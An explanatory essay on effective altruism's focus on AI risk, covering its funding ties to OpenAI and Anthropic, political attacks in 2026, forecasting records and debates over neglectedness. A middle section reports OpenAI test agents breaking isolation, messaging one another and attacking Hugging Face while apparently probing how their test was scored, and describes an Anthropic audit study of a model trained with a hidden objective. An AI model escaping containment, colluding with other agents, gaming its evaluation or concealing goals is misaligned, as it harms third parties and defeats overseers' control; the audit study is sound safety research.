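Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the rules would apply only to the most powerful models, so the costs would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic and give smaller companies an advantage. He and Raji could both be right, because a start-up that builds small models would be exempt, while one trying to catch up with the leaders would bear the costs.

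The companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

### The OpenAI grant

EA's best-documented tie to an AI company is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit less than two years old. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. In response, Open Philanthropy proposed paying the grant over three years and forming a partnership, which it expected to provide most of the benefit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance with another board member.

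Its staff reasoned that AI safety would matter most if transformative AI came within twenty years. They thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence in that case than organisations that only tried to reduce the risks. They also hoped the partnership would make safety research more respectable and open up careers in it.

The staff also disclosed some close personal relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

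At the time, Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought the two organisations were really trading endorsements, with OpenAI gaining acceptance as a safety project. His complaint is close to the ethics researchers', but he was a blogger whose post also appeared on LessWrong.

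Politico found that Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. That gave Moskovitz a reason to think well of Altman, but Karnofsky had wanted to make AI a priority since 2014, before OpenAI existed.

### Anthropic's investors and relatives

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried all invested in Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei helped found in 2021. By 2023, according to Politico, Luke Muehlhauser was both in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy and one of Anthropic's four board members. He had earlier run the Singularity Institute. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and AFP reports that he now works at the company.

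Anthropic's leaders play down the company's connection to effective altruism. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes Daniela Amodei as saying, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic trains its models on, said EA was "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has also denied being a member. These statements may accurately describe how they see themselves, but they don't change the company's ties to EA through investment, marriage and early hiring. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites Time's finding of deep EA ties among Anthropic's first employees and funders.

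Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays Forbes's reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes estimated that they held at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation, about seven times what Coefficient Giving spent on all its causes in 2025. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. If so, he has no selfish motive for protecting the company, but the foundation can still give away more money if Anthropic does well.

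The writer Kevin Bass went further, alleging that this wealth pays for favourable safety reviews by METR, the testing group, and for alarming journalism that keeps Anthropic's value high. Protos did not check his claims, but it found records of $3.7 million from Coefficient Giving to the Tarbell Center, which supports reporting on AI. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but doesn't let donors control its reporting. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. The payments to Tarbell are a fair reason to ask how independent its journalists are, but they aren't evidence that anyone bought an article or a favourable review.

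### From funder to think tank to Congress

Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the AI expertise that Washington relied on. The table's figures come from Politico's investigation, and the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* gives the same total for Georgetown.

| Organisation | Money from Open Philanthropy | Links to government and AI companies |
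|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $97 million, 2019–2021 | Its founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to the Biden White House |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million for its first fellows, 2022 | Fellows worked for senators, federal departments and think tanks, and one came straight from OpenAI |
| RAND, a think tank | $15.5 million, spring 2023 | Matheny, by then its head, recommended licensing to Congress and became a trustee of Anthropic |

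Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy, not an AI company, had paid for the first fellows, so his claim rested partly on the inference that its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic made it part of the industry. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no particular policy and didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk. But a 2022 planning document said the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity".

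The evidence is firmer that some people in this network pushed for particular laws. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND and a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at another group of nonprofits. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the draft wasn't final.

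Some of the connections are weaker than they look. Ben Buchanan went from the Georgetown centre into the Biden administration while the university kept paying his salary. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, show that the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy's grants weren't paying a federal official. Of RAND's $15.5 million, $10 million was for biosecurity, an unlikely choice if the aim was to enrich AI companies, although some of that work concerned AI's possible use in making weapons.

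### The Trump administration's case

The political attacks grew in September 2026, after Amodei and the heads of other leading AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI czar and still advised him, said groups linked to EA formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and wanted rules that could handicap the United States against other countries. In October 2025 he had made an accusation close to Raji's, that Anthropic was using fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups.

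Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he predicted, without offering evidence, that people would soon learn who the doomsayers were really working for, and implied that it was someone hostile to the country.

A memo that circulated in the White House that month made the case at greater length. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that its author is a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there, though AFP and others have called it a White House memo. The author claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the network. The author also calls Amodei's family's ties to EA philanthropy "The Anthropic knot" and accuses the movement of putting "shrimp over families".

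The family ties are real, and Open Philanthropy had disclosed the main ones nine years earlier. EA donors also did pay to train many of the people who now warn about AI. The memo goes on to judge their motives, and includes complaints about veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds that have little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, alleges that effective altruists planned the summer 2026 calls for an AI slowdown in advance. Its evidence consists of employment histories, funding ties, EA Forum accounts and the timing of events. For instance, The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI, 18 minutes before he announced his resignation himself. That suggests he had arranged the publicity beforehand, as people with news to announce often do. Opening a forum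 account in 2014 isn't evidence that someone joined a plot in 2026. By The Stanford Review's own count, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in favour of slowing down, and it would be hard to organise that many people in secret.

According to ABC Color, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because in both a small, enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and restricts everyone else for their own good. His argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, since someone can sincerely fear AI and still be wrong to think that a few experts should decide how fast it develops. The Economist makes a similar point in an editorial in the Hindustan Times, though it thinks that effective altruists are right to take the danger seriously.

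### Interests on the other side

People who play down the danger have interests too. Sacks invests in technology. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft, who have been promoting a more optimistic view of AI, sell the chips and computing power it runs on. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report that the administration worried that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. They describe the attacks on EA as a way to discredit a much broader anxiety. In one poll they cite, 63 percent of Americans, very few of whom can have been paid by EA donors, thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

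The ethics researchers criticize the administration as well as EA. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) objects that the administration's proposals for Congress leave out discrimination, transparency and most questions of privacy. Sacks has dismissed state laws against algorithmic discrimination as "ideological meddling". On the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) contends that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build, while Trump's allies attack the movement for obstructing the industry.

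EA organisations have mostly replied by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them honestly, and that it could explain them better. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer points out that Alan Turing was warning about intelligent machines in the 1950s, and that GiveWell estimates donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. His reply is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists don't care about people, but it doesn't address the conflicts of interest. Levine addressed those more directly in 2023, when he called the idea that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees "misguided".

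### What the dates rule out

EA's concern about AI came before any support from AI companies, which suggests that the companies didn't create it. Yudkowsky's warnings are older than GiveWell, and when 80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016, OpenAI was a small nonprofit and Anthropic wouldn't be founded for another five years. Google was already rich and owned DeepMind, but it wasn't funding the movement's work on AI. In 2017, donors who were worried about AI gave money to an AI developer.

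The administration's account also fits poorly with the same years. In 2016 Karnofsky feared that publicity about AI might lead to premature regulation, which is not what he would be expected to fear if he were stirring up alarm to get regulation. Some people in the network did campaign for strict rules by 2023, but they had already been worried about AI for years.

Effective altruists also helped start OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Economist, because they believed that people who understood AI's dangers should control it. The added competition probably sped up AI development. Gebru's charge that the movement encouraged a race is therefore fairly well supported as a claim about consequences, but it can't explain why the movement chose AI.

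From 2021 on, financial interest is a more plausible influence. A foundation that pays for much of AI safety owns part of an AI company, many effective altruists work for such companies, and the movement's donors have made no comparable fortunes from preventing pandemics. How this interest would affect funding is less clear. Rules that burden Anthropic's rivals could help the company, but a long pause would hurt it. Self-interested funders would therefore probably prefer people who want to work with AI companies to people who want to stop them. AI safety funding did shift toward the first group, but the shift began around 2015, about six years before Moskovitz could have owned a share of Anthropic.

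## Have events since 2022 borne out the choice?

Events after 2022 can help explain why the focus on AI has deepened, though not why 80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016. They also provide a check on what early advocates of that focus predicted.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton had recently left Google, saying he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. He wasn't part of effective altruism, so his change of mind suggests that advances in AI could alarm people without the movement's influence. The statement was less independent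 of the movement, since Open Philanthropy had funded the group that organised it. It also didn't rank the risks it listed.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The Economist wrote in the Hindustan Times that many recent incidents resemble scenarios that effective altruists described on blogs years ago. It added that OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model on 28 September because it appeared too dangerous in testing.

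Bostrom and Yudkowsky had long argued that a capable system might seek access its makers never gave it, because access helps with almost any goal. The Hugging Face attack fits that argument. It is weaker evidence about AI in ordinary use, because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack something. It is not evidence that such systems could kill everyone.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

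Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had to give numerical forecasts, so their record is easier to judge than a blog's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers, including four about tests of what AI systems can do. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
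|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. Its strength is probably closer to that of any single result, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

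Across all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Climate experts had expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters had expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. AI experts had also expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were closer to the truth.

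The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between how accurate people had been on the short-term questions and how likely they thought each long-term catastrophe was. So nobody can use this record to decide between the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI and the experts' estimate of 3 percent.

Superforecasters could admit that they badly underestimated AI progress and still think extinction very unlikely. When told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1 percent. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent.

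### What the early advocates got right

In April 2026, Matthews admitted that he had been wrong about AI and cited several forecasts as reasons to trust the people he had once dismissed. The predictions about AI in 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts from effective altruism circles, made at the end of 2024 were very accurate, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, it was on track to reach $650–700 billion.

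In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay describing how he expected AI to develop up to 2026. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with him and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

These forecasts are impressive, but people selected them after the outcomes were known. A fair count would include the misses. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, for example, Bostrom's circle thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction. Timing has also been hard to predict. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that forecast dates for transformative AI became much earlier in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models came out, but by the end of the year were later than they had been before those models.

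Forecasting is only part of the case for working on AI. Early advocates made several claims, and events have tested some much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI could become very capable within a few decades | Strong support: progress has outrun the forecasts of both experts and superforecasters |
| AI systems would sometimes act against their makers' wishes | Some support, mostly from tests, including the attack on Hugging Face |
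| AI would become powerful suddenly, as many at MIRI expected | Little support: AI has improved quickly, but over a long series of releases |
| Advanced AI could cause human extinction | Untested |
| Starting work early would reduce the danger | Disputed |

Humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence about whether AI will cause extinction, because few people expected the systems of the mid-2020s to be able to cause it. Many effective altruists never thought extinction likely. Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many of them, including some who work in AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone.

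### Did an early start help?

Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who at first found the movement's interest in AI off-putting, told AFP that without its pioneers nobody would take the issue seriously even today. One reader of Matthews's post on the EA Forum doubted that, though the reader had expected little from AI and conceded that the AI safety community had been right about its progress. The reader argued that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar long before, and that companies might have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers don't want a product nobody understands.

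Other readers replied that people from effective altruism had staffed government AI safety institutes and outside testing groups, often for lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere. They argued that it was better to have this work done sooner, even if someone else would eventually have done it. None of them could name a disaster that the work had prevented, which one reader thought unsurprising because AI hadn't yet been able to cause one.

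Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A sceptical reader compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish. The experiment shows that a method can work, but Anthropic had planted the objective itself, and a dangerous system might hide one that nobody had planted.

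A more damaging objection is that the early start made things worse. henryaj raises this possibility in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, in reply to Matthews. Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the dangers of AI, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, and people in the movement later helped start Anthropic for similar reasons. Safety research has had commercial uses too. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to help make it do what people want. OpenAI then used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

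If this sped up AI, the advocates' accurate forecasts are less of a vindication, because some advocates helped bring about the progress they had predicted. How much they contributed is hard to tell, since Google had the researchers, computers and money to build large language models without them. But anyone who believes that the movement greatly changed the course of AI should count any acceleration among its effects, along with the institutes and safety tests.

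### The bet at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours responded to rapid progress in AI by narrowing its work. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025), posted on the EA Forum that March, gave as one reason that companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. Staff at 80,000 Hours called the strategy a bet that might fail. They also acknowledged that doing so little on other problems would leave them more neglected, and invited someone to start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

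A commenter called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader work if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a chosen test by 2030. The organisation gave no figures, but said it would look for signs that its plan was going wrong and would have "a reasonably high threshold" for changing course.

Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours changed its AGI forecast from "by 2030" to "within the next decade" but kept the same strategy. It explained that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above one half.

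That is defensible, since a delay of a few years still leaves little time to prepare. But the delay weakens the main new reason for the decision, and without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot tell how long a delay would have to be to reverse the decision.

### AI safety without effective altruism

As AI safety has grown, many people who came to it through effective altruism have stopped identifying with the movement. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) reports that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on university campuses. Some people in AI safety told him that EA had served its purpose by noticing AI about ten years before everyone else, and could now fade away. Others wanted EA to return to global health and animal welfare.

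MacAskill wants EA to help society handle the arrival of AGI, including problems that AI safety mostly leaves out, such as AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion by machines, and what people might owe to AI systems with their own interests. He suggests that about 15 percent of members should work on these problems for now, and 30 percent or more later.

His argument is largely about neglectedness. He estimates that a new technical safety researcher at some companies can earn around $1 million a year, including shares, while the newer problems have almost no training programmes. Timing also matters, because a twenty-year-old student who needs three years to become useful would start contributing to technical safety in 2028, which might be too late if AGI came soon. But problems of power and rights would remain after AGI arrived.

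In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025), who runs the 80,000 Hours website, defends the movement's role by arguing that nobody yet knows which work on AI helps, so the field needs people who keep questioning their plans. AI also offers money, power and excitement, and she thinks a community with openly moral aims helps its members resist these temptations.

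Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied that EA's version of AI safety was "a talent program for Anthropic". She thought that young members were learning to want elite jobs at AI companies, and that the supposedly open question of how to make AI go well always got the same answer. Ben West, another member, had a different experience, though neither of them had a systematic count. Effective altruists made up more than 80 percent of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on, but by his estimate they made up less than a quarter of the companies' trust and safety teams.

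Another critic complained that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the analysis finished, when comparing problems had been the core of EA. Koehler answered that people trying to do good always need some intermediate goal. The critic had also met people who had completed an AI safety course but did not seem to know what an existential risk was. If such recruits become common, AI safety could keep growing even if a new comparison favoured pandemics, because many people in the field would never have compared the problems themselves.

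### Is AI still neglected?

Transformer reported that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told the publication that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in universities. People who still call AI safety neglected usually compare it with the AI industry. Philanthropists' roughly $1.8 billion for 2026 is less than $3 for every $1,000 that companies were on track to spend on AI infrastructure.

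The movement's formula doesn't use that comparison, though the companies' spending matters indirectly because it may lead to dangerous systems sooner. On some estimates, AI's lead over pandemics under the formula has shrunk, and AI now scores less than twice as high.

A cause-neutral movement could still put most of its new effort into AI. MacAskill compares EA to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that will back any kind of company but has recently put most of its money into AI because it expects the largest returns there. He also wants people and money to spread out as the best-known work becomes crowded, as the criteria would recommend. But his illustrative list of problems for EA keeps pandemics, adds many questions about AI, and omits nuclear war and climate change.

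An impartial search might produce that list, or the list might reflect where its author and his colleagues already spend their time. To find out, people would have to compare the risks again from the beginning, and MacAskill says very few effective altruists now work on finding new causes.
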